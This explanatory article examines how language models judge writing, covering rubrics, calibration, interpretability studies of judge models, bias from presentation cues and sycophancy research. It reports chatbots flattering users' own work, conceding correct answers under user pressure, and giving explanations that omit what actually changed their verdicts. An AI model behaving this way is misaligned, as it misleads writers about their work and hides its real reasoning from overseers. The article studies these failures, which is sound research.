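# Calibration and Grounding of Language Models' Judgements of Writing

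## What is a language model doing when it says a piece of writing is good?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that companies have adapted for conversation, and many people use them as first readers of their own work. Someone pastes in an essay and asks "Is this good?", and the chatbot replies that the essay is exceptionally strong, the voice is distinctive and the ending could perhaps be tighter. Sometimes it calls the piece one of the best essays it has read on the subject. A *verdict* is any such statement about how good a text is, in words or as a number. It reads like an answer from a teacher or an editor, but whether it means the same thing depends on how the model produced it.

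### How the reply comes about

The model works on a single stretch of text, the *prompt*, which holds the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the essay and the question. It splits this text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the end, and runs the computation again. If x is the prompt and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

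P(t₁ … tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on both the essay and what the reply already contains. Once the reply contains "exceptionally strong", a list of strengths is more likely to follow than a list of faults. The model can produce the word "strong" without first retrieving other essays or filling in a mark sheet. Many current chatbots write out some reasoning before they answer, and some can search the web, so they can compare or mark the essay first. But that requires a separate step, which a user who has typed only three words has not requested.

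The probabilities come from training. In *pretraining*, developers have the model predict the next token across a very large body of text and adjust its parameters to reduce the errors. That text includes essays and what people write about them, such as reviews, workshop comments and blurbs. A model with only this training is good at continuing text but bad at conversation. *A Confederacy of Models* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, 2023), an early test of chatbots as story writers, excluded such models because they generally cannot handle a request in ordinary language.

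Developers therefore train the model further, on examples of instructions and good responses, and on human preferences: people compare candidate replies, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind that people preferred. It matters that the raters compare *replies*. A rater who prefers one answer to "Is my essay good?" over another has judged the answer, perhaps for its tact or its detail, and need not have any settled idea of how good the essay is. (Praise is also pleasant to receive, which gives this training a pull towards kindness.)

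None of this makes the reply meaningless. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024), a philosophical paper on whether chatbots can assert anything, sets out an argument by the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn. They argue that the outputs of a merely pretrained model may function only to be probable, whereas the right further training can give a model's outputs the function of being true or informative. That condition is hard to meet for verdicts on essays, because developers have no reference for essay quality comparable to the atlas they can use to check answers about capital cities.

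Butlin and Viebahn also deny that current chatbots assert in the full sense, since losing credibility is not bad for a chatbot. An editor who calls a dull essay superb loses credibility when other people read it, and is worse off as a result. Williams and Bayne prefer an intermediate category, "proto-assertion". On either view, the essay's author cannot trust a chatbot's praise on the grounds that the chatbot has a stake in being believed, and has to ask what the praise indicates.

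### Four readings of "exceptionally strong"

Calling a piece of writing good could mean that it is better than most pieces of its kind, or that it scores near the top of some scale. It could also be a prediction that readers will admire the piece and finish it, or kind encouragement to keep writing.

The comparison, the score and the prediction can each be wrong independently. The comparison is wrong if most essays of that kind are better, and the score is wrong if the people who use the scale would have given a lower one. The prediction is wrong if readers give up in the second paragraph. Encouragement can only be unhelpful or insincere.

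Human feedback mixes them too, often deliberately. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, reported on a study in which researchers told the people commenting on pupils' history essays to "glow and grow", which meant praising something first and then naming one area to improve. A commenter who does this will praise a poor essay as well as a good one. Pupils mostly learn that a teacher's opening praise may not reflect the quality of their essay. This seems easier to forget with a chatbot, whose opening compliment can look like a measurement.

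A writing tool can keep the readings apart, whereas an ordinary chat reply combines them in one warm paragraph. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes a tool, modelled on the practice of university writing centres, that generates critique and praise in separate steps and applies different tests to each. One kind of critique describes how the writing comes across to a reader. Praise has to identify a real strength and refer to detailed content.

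When a model says "One of the best essays I have read", the sentence is false as a report of a comparison made in the conversation, which contains only one essay. Nor can the model compare the essay with a stored set of essays from its training data. A historian writing about ChatGPT in *Collections* (2023) offered the image of a system that had read every book in a library once, distilled the statistical relations between the words, and then burned the library. The image is a little too strong, since models do retain stretches of much-copied texts, but they have no collection of past essays, each with a judgement attached, to consult while replying. People write sentences like this about essays they admire, and the model has learned where such sentences are used.

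### The case for an implicit standard

A fair objection is that an editor who has read ten thousand submissions does not recall them one by one either. Reading them has given the editor a standard, so the editor's judgement that a new piece is "unusually good" is informative even though the editor did not compare it with others at the time. Training on a vast number of texts, including texts about other texts, might give a model something similar.

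There is evidence that a language model's judgements of writing track its quality. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) gave the model DeepSeek R1 thirty texts from six tiers, from the openings of novels by Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf, through journalism and blogs, to anonymous forum posts. The model put 24 of the 30 in the right tier. Moëll then damaged five canonical passages by simplifying the vocabulary and sentence structure and removing rhythm, imagery and voice. When all these changes were applied at once, scores fell by an average of 5.6 points on a ten-point scale.

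This is a coarse test. The tiers differ in genre as well as quality, and telling a wire-service report from a Reddit post does not take much taste. Recognising famous work may also have helped the model, which named the author or work in six of its thirty reasoning traces, all in the top two tiers. The four novel openings it recognised averaged 9.5, while the one it did not recognise, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, got 8. That sample is tiny, and reputation alone cannot explain why the damaged passages lost so many points.

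Student essays are closer to what people paste into chatbots. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed such essays to small language models and used a simple formula to predict the human scores from the models' internal activity. They fitted the formula on essays from some assignments and tested it on essays from another. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement, and larger disagreements lower the score more. The best model averaged 0.654. When they gave one model only the essay, without the assignment or the instruction to evaluate, agreement was still 0.527. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test essays to choose the most predictive part of each network.

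The objection is partly right, because the model does have information about quality and a bare verdict may draw on it. But Chi and colleagues needed thousands of human-scored essays to turn that information into marks, with the human scores supplying the scale. A user who asks "Is this good?" hasn't supplied a scale, and can't tell how much of the reply reflects the model's implicit standard and how much is politeness.

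### Tying a verdict to something

*Grounding* means tying a verdict to something a reader can check outside the model's impression. Most of the methods come from work on *judge models*, which are language models used to score or compare texts rather than chat with the author.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes the two basic set-ups. The judge either scores one text on its own (*pointwise scoring*) or picks the better of two (*pairwise comparison*). Either set-up can include a *reference*, a text of known quality or a model answer for the judge to compare with. Pairwise comparison is the natural choice for finding a preference. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of models marking mathematics, notes that pointwise scoring matters where people need calibrated absolute judgements, for instance in educational feedback.

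A *rubric* is a written list of criteria with a description of each score level. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams had human raters use one with ten criteria, each worth ten points. Five covered writing in general, such as plot logic and the avoidance of cliché. The other five were specific to the assignment, which was to narrate a single combat between the hero of a comic novel and a pterodactyl, so a well-written story without a pterodactyl would have lost marks. Some rubrics have no score levels. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a kind in which the judge answers yes or no on each criterion and does not have to decide what a score of 7 means.

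*Anchor essays* are essays that human raters have already scored. They define a scale by example, so a new essay gets a 4 if it resembles the anchor essays that scored a 4.

Cutting across all this is the difference between judging against criteria and judging against other people's work. A driving test is the first sort of judgement and a race is the second. Pairwise comparison leans towards the race, and Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, show how far. They had models compare many pairs of student essays, estimated from the results a strength s for each essay, and converted strengths to marks like this:

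mark = lowest mark + (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) × (highest mark − lowest mark)

Here s_min and s_max are the strengths of the weakest and strongest essays in the set. The strongest essay in any set gets the highest mark on the scale. An unchanged essay will therefore tend to get a higher mark if it is moved from a strong class to a weak one. This does little harm in a large and varied collection, but it would be absurd for five drafts by the same person. The judge was given the rubric for every comparison, so it still used criteria to decide which essay was better, but the mark for a given strength depended on the other essays in the set.

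"Calibration" also has two senses here, which are easy to confuse. *Scale calibration* is agreement between a model's scores and the scale as human raters use it, so that a 4 from the model means the same as a 4 from them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models as essay graders, found that two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores disagreed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 about the same essays. The models differed in *severity*, which is how far a rater's scores fall on average below those of a reference group. Correcting for severity can remove some of the error in a model's scores, and 30 to 100 anchor essays were enough to achieve most of that reduction.

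Models can also fail in the opposite way. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models marked 55 physics essays using a marking scheme and scored examples. The examples brought the spread of the models' marks much closer to the human spread, but the marks were still close to useless for telling one essay from another: the rank correlation with the human marks, for the models taken together, was 0.034, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation. The human markers hardly agreed on an order themselves, so the low correlation is not entirely due to the models.

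*Confidence calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model says it is 90% sure in each of a hundred judgements of which essay is better, expert readers will agree with about ninety of them. A marker can be well calibrated in this sense despite marking harshly, or badly overconfident despite understanding the scale perfectly. A score of nine out of ten rates the writing and does not mean the marker is 90% confident.

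### One essay, four questions

Suppose a writer plans to enter a competition with an essay arguing that her city should make its buses free. She shows the essay to the same model in four separate conversations.

She first asks whether the essay is good. The model replies that it is an exceptionally strong essay with a clear voice and a compelling argument. The reply expresses approval and names two qualities, but it mentions no other essays, scale or particular readers, so all four readings remain possible. If the jury rejects the essay the next week, that won't show the reply was wrong, because it made no claim that the jury's decision could contradict.

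When asked for a score out of ten, the model gives an 8. This rules out some readings because it places the writing on a scale, but nobody has said what the points on that scale mean. In the marking guide that Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams used, 1 to 4 is "emerging", 5 to 8 is "competent" and 9 to 10 is "sophisticated". An 8 there is the top of "competent", which is fainter praise than most people take "eight out of ten" to be. The model had no such guide, and another model might have given a 6 to express the same opinion.

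Next she supplies a rubric. One of its criteria comes from a Korean essay rubric that *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reproduces. The criterion gives 5 if the thesis fits the assignment well, 3 if parts of it do not, and 1 if the essay largely departs from the assignment. The model gives a 3 and adds that two paragraphs are about cycle lanes. She can check whether they are and decide for herself whether they belong. *iRULER* (2026) describes a similar tool, in which a model scores each criterion from its level descriptions. In its example, a text gets 3 for clarity, engagement and "brand alignment" and 2 for creativity. Brand alignment doesn't matter to her, and a rubric verdict is only as relevant as the rubric. She can't assume that the total score measures quality, because points on different criteria may not be equivalent. The Korean rubric, for example, prints only 0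 and 10 on its creativity scale, so a point there differs from a point for the thesis. The reply also doesn't include how the other entrants did.

Finally she pastes in a second essay and asks which is better. The model picks hers. This only ranks the two essays, which could both be excellent or both dreadful. She should also ask again with the essays in the opposite order, as Shibata and Miyamura did for every pair, counting conflicting answers as a tie. After that, how useful the answer is depends mostly on the second essay. Beating a friend's hasty draft means very little. If the second essay was last year's winning entry, even "slightly weaker than this one" would be useful, because a human jury has already ranked that essay.

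## How does a model reach a verdict, and do its stated reasons explain it?

When a model gives an essay 8 out of 10, the "8" is a token like any other, picked from several likely ones. Researchers can look at the probabilities of the other scores. If the developers have published the model's parameters, researchers can also look at the computation behind those probabilities and change parts of it to see how this affects the score.

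### From probabilities to a score

Suppose a prompt contains an essay, a rubric with five levels and, at the end, the words "The rating is". The model computes a number z for each token in its vocabulary, and a larger z makes the token more probable. A researcher who wants a rating keeps only the numbers for the tokens "1" to "5" and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(s) = exp(z_s) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄) + exp(z₅))

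Say the probabilities come out as 0.01 for a 1, 0.04 for a 2, 0.15 for a 3, 0.60 for a 4 and 0.20 for a 5. The *expected score* is the average of the five scores, weighted by their probabilities:

(1 × 0.01) + (2 × 0.04) + (3 × 0.15) + (4 × 0.60) + (5 × 0.20) = 3.94

Rounding this gives 4, which is also the most probable score. But if the software samples a token according to the probabilities, it returns a 5 in 20% of runs and a 3 or lower in another 20%. A writer who asks once and gets a 5 can't tell that a 4 was three times as likely.

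The expected score can separate essays that round to the same number, such as a 3.6 and a 4.4, but it can also hide a split between very low and very high scores. Probabilities of 0.265 on a 1 and 0.735 on a 5 also give 3.94, with none on the scores in between. A probability of 0.60 on a 4 does not imply that expert readers would give a 4 in 60% of such cases. Confidence calibration of this kind needs a separate check against real ratings.

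### Following a mistake through the network

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token of the prompt has a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*. Within each layer, *attention* carries information from one token's position to another's, and the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) transforms the numbers at each position separately. The model computes the next token from the activations at the last position, so anything about the text that affects the rating must reach that position.

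Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, traced this path in Themis and Prometheus, two small models trained as judges. They used summaries of news articles and had GPT-4o plant one error in each. Four of the eight kinds of error made the summary harder to read: a wrong preposition, a wrong tense, a misspelling, and clauses or sentences out of order. The other four made it inaccurate: a swapped name, a changed number or date, a pronoun that referred to the wrong person or thing, and a negation or antonym that reversed the meaning.

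Vasava and Jiang then used *causal tracing*. They ran the judge on the damaged summary but, at one place in the network, swapped in the activations from a run on the clean summary, and measured how far the rating recovered:

effect = (X_patched − X_damaged) / (X_clean − X_damaged)

X is a measure of the rating, such as the expected score. If the clean summary scores 4.2 and the damaged one 3.2, and the swap raises the damaged one's score to 3.9, the effect is 0.7. An effect near 1 means the judge's response to the error depends on activations at that place.

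The error first showed up at the damaged words, in the MLPs of the earliest layers. In attention, the effect of a wrong preposition then spread over the next two or three tokens, where the surrounding grammar is, while the effect of a swapped name or number stayed on the changed token. Vasava and Jiang interpret the second pattern as a comparison with the facts elsewhere in the article. Around layers 13 to 15 of 32, attention carried the result to the last position, though in Prometheus this routing spread over more layers. MLPs in later layers then built up the rating.

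To see when the rating formed, Vasava and Jiang converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last, a technique called the *logit lens*. The five rating tokens had almost no probability until about layer 22. Their probability then rose steeply, around layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. The rating depended on the type of error. Themis gave a 2 for swapped names and reversed meanings, a 4 for a wrong tense and a 3 for most other errors, roughly as a careful reader might rank them.

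These judges had the source article in the prompt, so they could compare a wrong date in the summary with the right one a few paragraphs earlier. A model judging an essay on the French Revolution usually has no such article and can catch a wrong date only from what it learned in training. Vasava and Jiang also kept only the pairs in which the error changed the rating, because their formula divides by that change. Their results therefore describe what happens when a judge responds to an error, not how often it responds. Llama-3-8B, the general model that Themis's developers started from, changed its rating for only about 39% of the pairs, far fewer than Themis did. When it did respond, it showed much the same routing, with the rating forming two layers later, so training as a judge seems to have refined a process that was already there.

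A model may also have in effect settled on a rating before the layer at which the rating becomes readable. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) compared the two points in 39 judge models that chose between pairs of answers. Swapping activations typically began to flip the verdict a little over halfway through the network, but the lens could read the verdict only about nine tenths of the way through. When judges scored one answer against a rubric, the decision formed in the last tenth of the network. These two judges' ratings became visible around layer 26, which is therefore only a rough guide to when the judges reached them.

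### What the score leaves out

A model can carry information about quality to the end of its network and still give a score that reflects it poorly. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested for this using 1,600 news summaries. Three experts had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 scored the same summaries on each criterion, and the researchers took the rounded expected score as the model's answer.

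They also recorded the activations just before the rating and broke them down into simpler components, called *features*. A few dozen features were active disproportionately often on summaries the experts had rated well, or on summaries they had rated badly. Haldar and colleagues then fitted a *probe* on 1,280 summaries and tested it on the other 320. The probe is a simple formula that predicts the experts' rating from those features. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance, and negative where two raters disagree systematically.

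The probes agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did in seven of the eight combinations of judge and criterion. The exception was Gemma 3 on consistency, where agreement was 0.64 for the reported score and 0.56 for the probe. The largest gap was for Gemma 3 on fluency, where agreement was -0.42 for the reported score and 0.56 for the probe. For Gemma 3 on coherence, the probe raised agreement from 0.50 to 0.68. The gains on relevance were small enough to be due to chance.

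Gemma 3's main problem was scale calibration, as it scored fluency much more severely than the experts did. The experts gave 86% of all the summaries a 5, while Gemma 3 usually scored lower and matched them on only 13%. The rubric may have contributed to this severity, because it required sentences without formatting problems and the summaries in this collection are entirely in lower case. Gemma 3's unrounded scores still had a modest positive correlation with the experts' ranking (0.25, where 1 is the same order), so the negative figure doesn't mean that it preferred the worse-written summaries.

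A probe fitted on expert ratings learns how experts use the scale, which the judge was never shown. To separate this advantage from what the activations add, Haldar and colleagues fitted another formula on the same ratings, using only the judge's five output probabilities. For Gemma 3 on fluency, this formula reached 0.38. Learning the scale therefore accounts for most of the rise from -0.42 to 0.56, and the remaining 0.18 is a fairer estimate of what the activations added.

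There is still good evidence that the judges registered something about the writing. A formula based on 13 surface properties, such as sentence length and punctuation, never scored above 0.14 on any criterion. The useful features also differed between criteria. When Haldar and colleagues selected features separately on two halves of the data, the two sets for the same criterion overlapped much more than sets for different criteria, which would not happen if the judges had only a single impression of "good".

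Mukherjee and Sitaram found a much bigger loss on one task and none on another. The bigger loss was on LLMBar, a collection of answer pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. Fifty model judges agreed with the human choice 45.6% of the time, which is below chance, while probes fitted on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. Part of the probes' accuracy came from a shortcut, since always choosing the shorter answer would have been right about 80% of the time. With the influence of length and other surface features removed, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes fitted on shuffled labels.

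On the other task, judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, and the probes did no better than the judges' own scores. The evidence is limited to two benchmarks in Indian languages, with only 80 human scores in each. Even so, it qualifies the result from Haldar and colleagues, who also had judges score one text at a time. When a model marks a single essay, a probe may not recover a much better verdict than the mark the model gives.

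A successful probe proves only that the activations contain the information. It does not prove that the judge used it to reach its verdict, and neither research team claims that it does. The automatic descriptions available for Gemma 3's features add to the doubt, because they mention numbers and code far more often than anything about writing. That may be partly because the researchers looked at the position where the model was about to produce a number.

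A model's verdict can also depend on the form of the question. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a smaller Gemma 3 model compared two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The answers do not flatly contradict each other, because 3 is the midpoint of the scale, but anyone who saw only the "No" would get a different impression of the model's judgement.

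Feldhus and colleagues traced this kind of inconsistency in five open models, on tasks from judging grammar to rating restaurant-style reviews. They found that components in the middle and later layers contributed to the judgement whatever the answer format, and that other components near the end turned it into a digit or a word. They attributed the inconsistency to the second group. If essay verdicts work the same way, a model could use the same assessment to answer "Score this out of five" and "Is this ready to submit?" and still give answers that do not match.

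### Cues that move a score

Scores can also respond to factors unrelated to quality. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the presentation of answers to 4,500 benchmark questions but kept their factual content. Some versions named a prestigious or an outdated model as the source, some reported what other reviewers thought, and some claimed the answer had been carefully revised. Others changed the length, tone, citations or the author's stated social identity. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10.

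Unfavourable cues lowered scores more than favourable cues raised them. The average drop ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favourable cues raised the average score by at most 0.24 points, even when Xu and colleagues counted only the kinds that tended to help. In Llama-3.1-8B, a note that most reviewers had disliked the answer lowered the score by 1.56 points on average. A note that most reviewers had liked it also lowered the score on all nine benchmarks. The only favourable cue that clearly raised this model's scores was the claim of careful revision, which added about 0.8 points.

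Xu and colleagues then looked inside three open models, chiefly Llama-3.1-8B. They took cases in which a cue had shifted the score and worked out the direction v in which it had moved the activations. While the model scored other answers, they added a multiple of v to the activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α gave an answer without the cue the kind of score that the cue would have produced, and a negative α brought the score of an answer with the cue close to its original value. Random directions of the same length moved scores by about a tenth as much or less. So the direction affects the score and does not merely accompany the bias, although Xu and colleagues do not claim that cues act only through it. A simple formula using the activations could also help predict which answers would lose points. On three benchmarks not used in fitting, when given one answer that would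 lose points and one that would not, it ranked them correctly 82% of the time, against about 63% for a language model that saw only the text.

Removing a bias from a model does not necessarily make it a better judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram eliminated a preference for longer answers by editing the judges' activations, but agreement with human choices did not change. The judges still needed some other basis for telling which answer was better.

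This evidence all comes from answers to benchmark questions, and cues may influence an essay's score more or less than they influence those answers. But people who show a chatbot their work often mention a deadline, a degree, three rounds of revision, or simply that the essay is theirs, and such cues can lead to sycophancy.

### Reasons that follow the verdict

Chatbots usually give reasons with a score, and whether those reasons can be used to check the score depends partly on which comes first. If the model writes "4" and then explains, the explanation cannot have produced the 4, because each token depends only on what comes before it. In the example with an expected score of 3.94, the software returns a 5 one time in five, and the model then gives reasons for a 5.

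The explanation could still be accurate, because the qualities that made a high score probable may also shape the explanation the model writes next. *Rationalisation* means giving plausible reasons that did not produce the verdict. To detect it, a researcher has to alter something that should not matter and see whether the verdict and the reasons change.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, did this with labels. They gave five small judge models a document and two summaries of it, and asked for a verdict followed by a few sentences of explanation. In most of the experiments, the summaries were paraphrases of each other, both written by the same language model. The researchers labelled one as coming from a language model and the other as coming from older summarising software.

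The texts stayed fixed while the labels varied. In the blind condition there were none. In the true condition summary A had the language-model label and summary B the software label, and in the flipped condition the labels changed places. (Since a language model had written both paraphrases, "true" and "flipped" are only names for the two arrangements.) A placebo condition used credible-looking badges that carried no information. In the last condition, the judge gave a verdict under flipped labels, then saw the true ones and could revise it. Tapwal and colleagues randomised the order in which the summaries appeared. These are the numbers of times, out of 1,000 comparisons, that each judge preferred summary A:

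| Judge | Blind | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Without labels, the choices split almost evenly, as they should for two versions of the same content. The prompt allowed ties, but no judge called one in this set-up. With labels, the choices became lopsided. When the labels were flipped, every judge still chose summary A at least three quarters of the time. If the judges had simply been following the language-model label, most of their choices would have switched to summary B. The placebo badges also produced lopsided choices, in the opposite direction for Qwen2.5-7B. Adding labels clearly affected the verdicts, but their meaning does not explain how.

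When Tapwal and colleagues showed the judges two identical texts under different labels, the judges called a tie about 98% of the time. Labels seem to have an effect only when the wording differs, even slightly.

The judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases after seeing the corrected labels. This is odd because, in the table, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B always chose summary A, whether the labels were true or flipped. The judges may have reacted more to being corrected than to the content of the new labels. A chatbot that changes its opinion after a writer tells it that it has misunderstood something may be doing the same.

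Explanations moved even when verdicts did not. To measure this, Tapwal and colleagues turned each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the distance between the explanations with and without labels:

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Identical explanations have a distance of 0. When the verdict stayed the same, the average distance was between 0.75 and 0.81. A distance of 0.75 would imply a cosine of -0.5, making the two explanations close to opposites, which is hard to believe of two short comments on the same pair of summaries. When the researchers instead padded a summary or made its tone more confident, the distance was only 0.08 to 0.28. The high figures suggest that the explanations changed a good deal, but they don't reliably show how much, and some of the change may be the same reason in different words.

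A second measure was whether the explanation had shifted towards the language of the labels. Among cases with an unchanged verdict, this happened in about 43% for Mistral-7B, 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, and at most 10% for the other three judges.

So the evidence for rationalisation is stronger for the verdicts than for the wording. When a label changed which of two equivalent summaries a model chose, the model left out a cause if it explained its choice only by completeness and fluency. Neither measure can show how often that happened, or whether the qualities the model named also affected its choice. Even if readers confirm that the chosen summary is more complete, they can't tell from the explanation whether completeness decided the choice.

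### Locking the evidence first

Tapwal and colleagues tried two ways of making the judges steadier. In the first, they told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the second, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations or references to the passages that supported them, and gave no verdict. It then scored each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only these notes, which it could not change, and the totals decided the verdict.

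Naming the criteria did little good. After the labels were corrected, judges still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts. Padding also swayed them more, raising the padded summary's share of wins by 9 to 14 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 without the criteria. The prompt printed in the paper asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the judges may have had no place to write out their reasoning first. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning in advance is useless.

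With locked notes, judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts after the correction, and padding shifted the results by at most 2 points. Much of this stability came from the judges calling ties in 82% to 94% of the blind comparisons. A tie was the right answer for these pairs. Two human annotators who looked at 100 of them called 94 and 92 ties.

With locked notes, the number of ties also barely changed when labels were added. Gemma-2-9B called 937 ties out of 1,000 without labels and 925 with true ones, whereas with the criteria alone it went from 840 to 215. But a judge that calls nearly everything a tie has few preferences for a label to change. These pairs are also too close to show whether locked notes would help a judge find the better of two drafts that really differ, and Tapwal and colleagues report neither confidence intervals nor variation between repeated runs. Still, locked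 notes, like rubrics that ask for quoted evidence, let readers check whether each quotation is in the text.

### From a rating to a chat reply

Judge models do detect flaws and differences in quality, but their scores can reflect these poorly, and their explanations may not identify what affected the score. It is much less clear how this applies to a chatbot that calls an essay "exceptionally strong".

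In the tracing experiments, the rating had to appear at one known position, as one of five known tokens. A chat reply has no such position, so a researcher would first have to decide which words count as the verdict. The praise may build up over several paragraphs, and by the time the model has written "This is an exceptionally", choosing "strong" over "weak" is hardly a fresh assessment of the essay.

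The faults were also easier to locate than most faults in essays. Vasava and Jiang left out stylistic changes because their method needs an error at identifiable tokens, such as a misspelling. No experiment here traced a fault that is spread over the whole text, such as an argument that assumes its conclusion or an ending that repeats the opening, and none used full-length essays.

Researchers can trace a model's activations only if they have access to its parameters, and companies keep those of the leading chatbots private. Xu and colleagues included GPT-4.1 in their tests of cues but could observe only its scores. When a chatbot reasons before it replies, its reasons could also influence the verdict. The label-swapping experiment did not test whether they do so when the chatbot judges an essay.

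A chatbot that praises a weak essay may have recognized the weakness and be acting politely, but for now, it may equally well have missed the problem. To show that it is being polite, researchers would have to take essays with known weaknesses, find information about those weaknesses in the chatbot's activations while it writes the praise, and then show that strengthening that information makes the praise less enthusiastic.

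## Why are verdicts on a user's own work often too kind?

One way to study a model's politeness from the outside is to keep a text the same and change only what the user says about it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this with five chatbots: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They used solutions to mathematics problems, and arguments and poems that language models had written. Each chatbot commented on a passage first without any hint of the user's opinion, and then after the user added that they really liked it, really disliked it, had written it or had not written it.

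GPT-4 judged whether each of these comments was more positive than the neutral one. The chatbots often gave warmer feedback when users said they liked or had written the passage, and colder feedback when users said they disliked it. This is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear.

Those chatbots are now old, but Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2026. They ran it without special instructions and with instructions to be rigorous and honest, to be supportive and criticise only gently, or to please the user above all. The table gives the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the user's remark made the feedback more positive. If the remark made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

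| User's remark | No special instructions | Honest | Supportive | Eager to please |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I really like" it | 94.7 | 65.2 | 91.6 | 90.4 |
| "I wrote" it | 79.5 | 64.4 | 81.1 | 80.8 |
| "I really dislike" it | 2.2 | 7.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| "I did not write" it | 45.6 | 48.0 | 39.1 | 37.6 |

Without special instructions, the model was warmer to users who said they had written the text about four times in five. Telling it to please the user hardly changed that, so by this measure it was already about as sycophantic towards authors without that instruction. Instructions to be honest helped, but the model still favoured authors and still judged almost anything the user disliked more harshly.

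These figures measure how often feedback became more positive, not by how much, so a slightly friendlier opening counts the same as calling a poor poem a masterpiece. The neutral condition may also not be entirely neutral. People who paste in a poem without comment have often written it, and a model could respond as if the user were the author. The test would then understate the effect of authorship.

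Models also give way when users argue. When Sharma and colleagues replied to chatbots' factual answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. Naveed and Fain had a simulated user keep arguing for a wrong answer. GPT-5.4-mini's final answer was right 59.6% of the time without special instructions, 81.9% when told to be honest and 8.7% when told to please. Without user pressure, it scored between 53% and 55% on ordinary test questions in all three conditions, so the instructions changed how it handled disagreement but had little effect on its general knowledge. A model could also give way when an author disputes a criticism, although a point about an essay's structure is harder to settle than a fact.

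### How training can reward the kinder reply

Developers commonly turn people's choices between replies into a *preference model*, a separate model that gives any reply a score r. In the usual version, the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The chatbot then writes many replies, the preference model scores them, and the developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. If people tend to choose agreeable replies, the preference model learns to score those replies higher, and the chatbot learns to write more of them.

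To find out whether people do choose such replies, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a public collection that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had gathered. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's own views. The researchers then fitted a formula to predict the human choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

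Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does and 0 if neither does, and each α is that feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices in comparisons not used to fit it, about as well as a large preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

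Training can magnify a small preference. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Suppose people choose the kinder of two otherwise equal replies 56% of the time. The scores then differ by ln(0.56 / 0.44), or about 0.24. A common form of this training also penalises the chatbot for drifting from its original behaviour, and at the optimum it multiplies the odds of the kinder reply by e^(0.24/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise elevenfold, so a chatbot that began by giving the kind and the frank reply equally often would end up giving the kind one about 92% of the time.

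Real training also rewards qualities other than agreeing with the user, and some of these discourage sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues selected replies that scored well with the preference model used for Claude 2, or trained a model to produce them, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also gave the same preference model a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Using this version to pick the best of many replies produced more truthful answers than using the original, so the original sometimes scored a more agreeable reply above a truer one.

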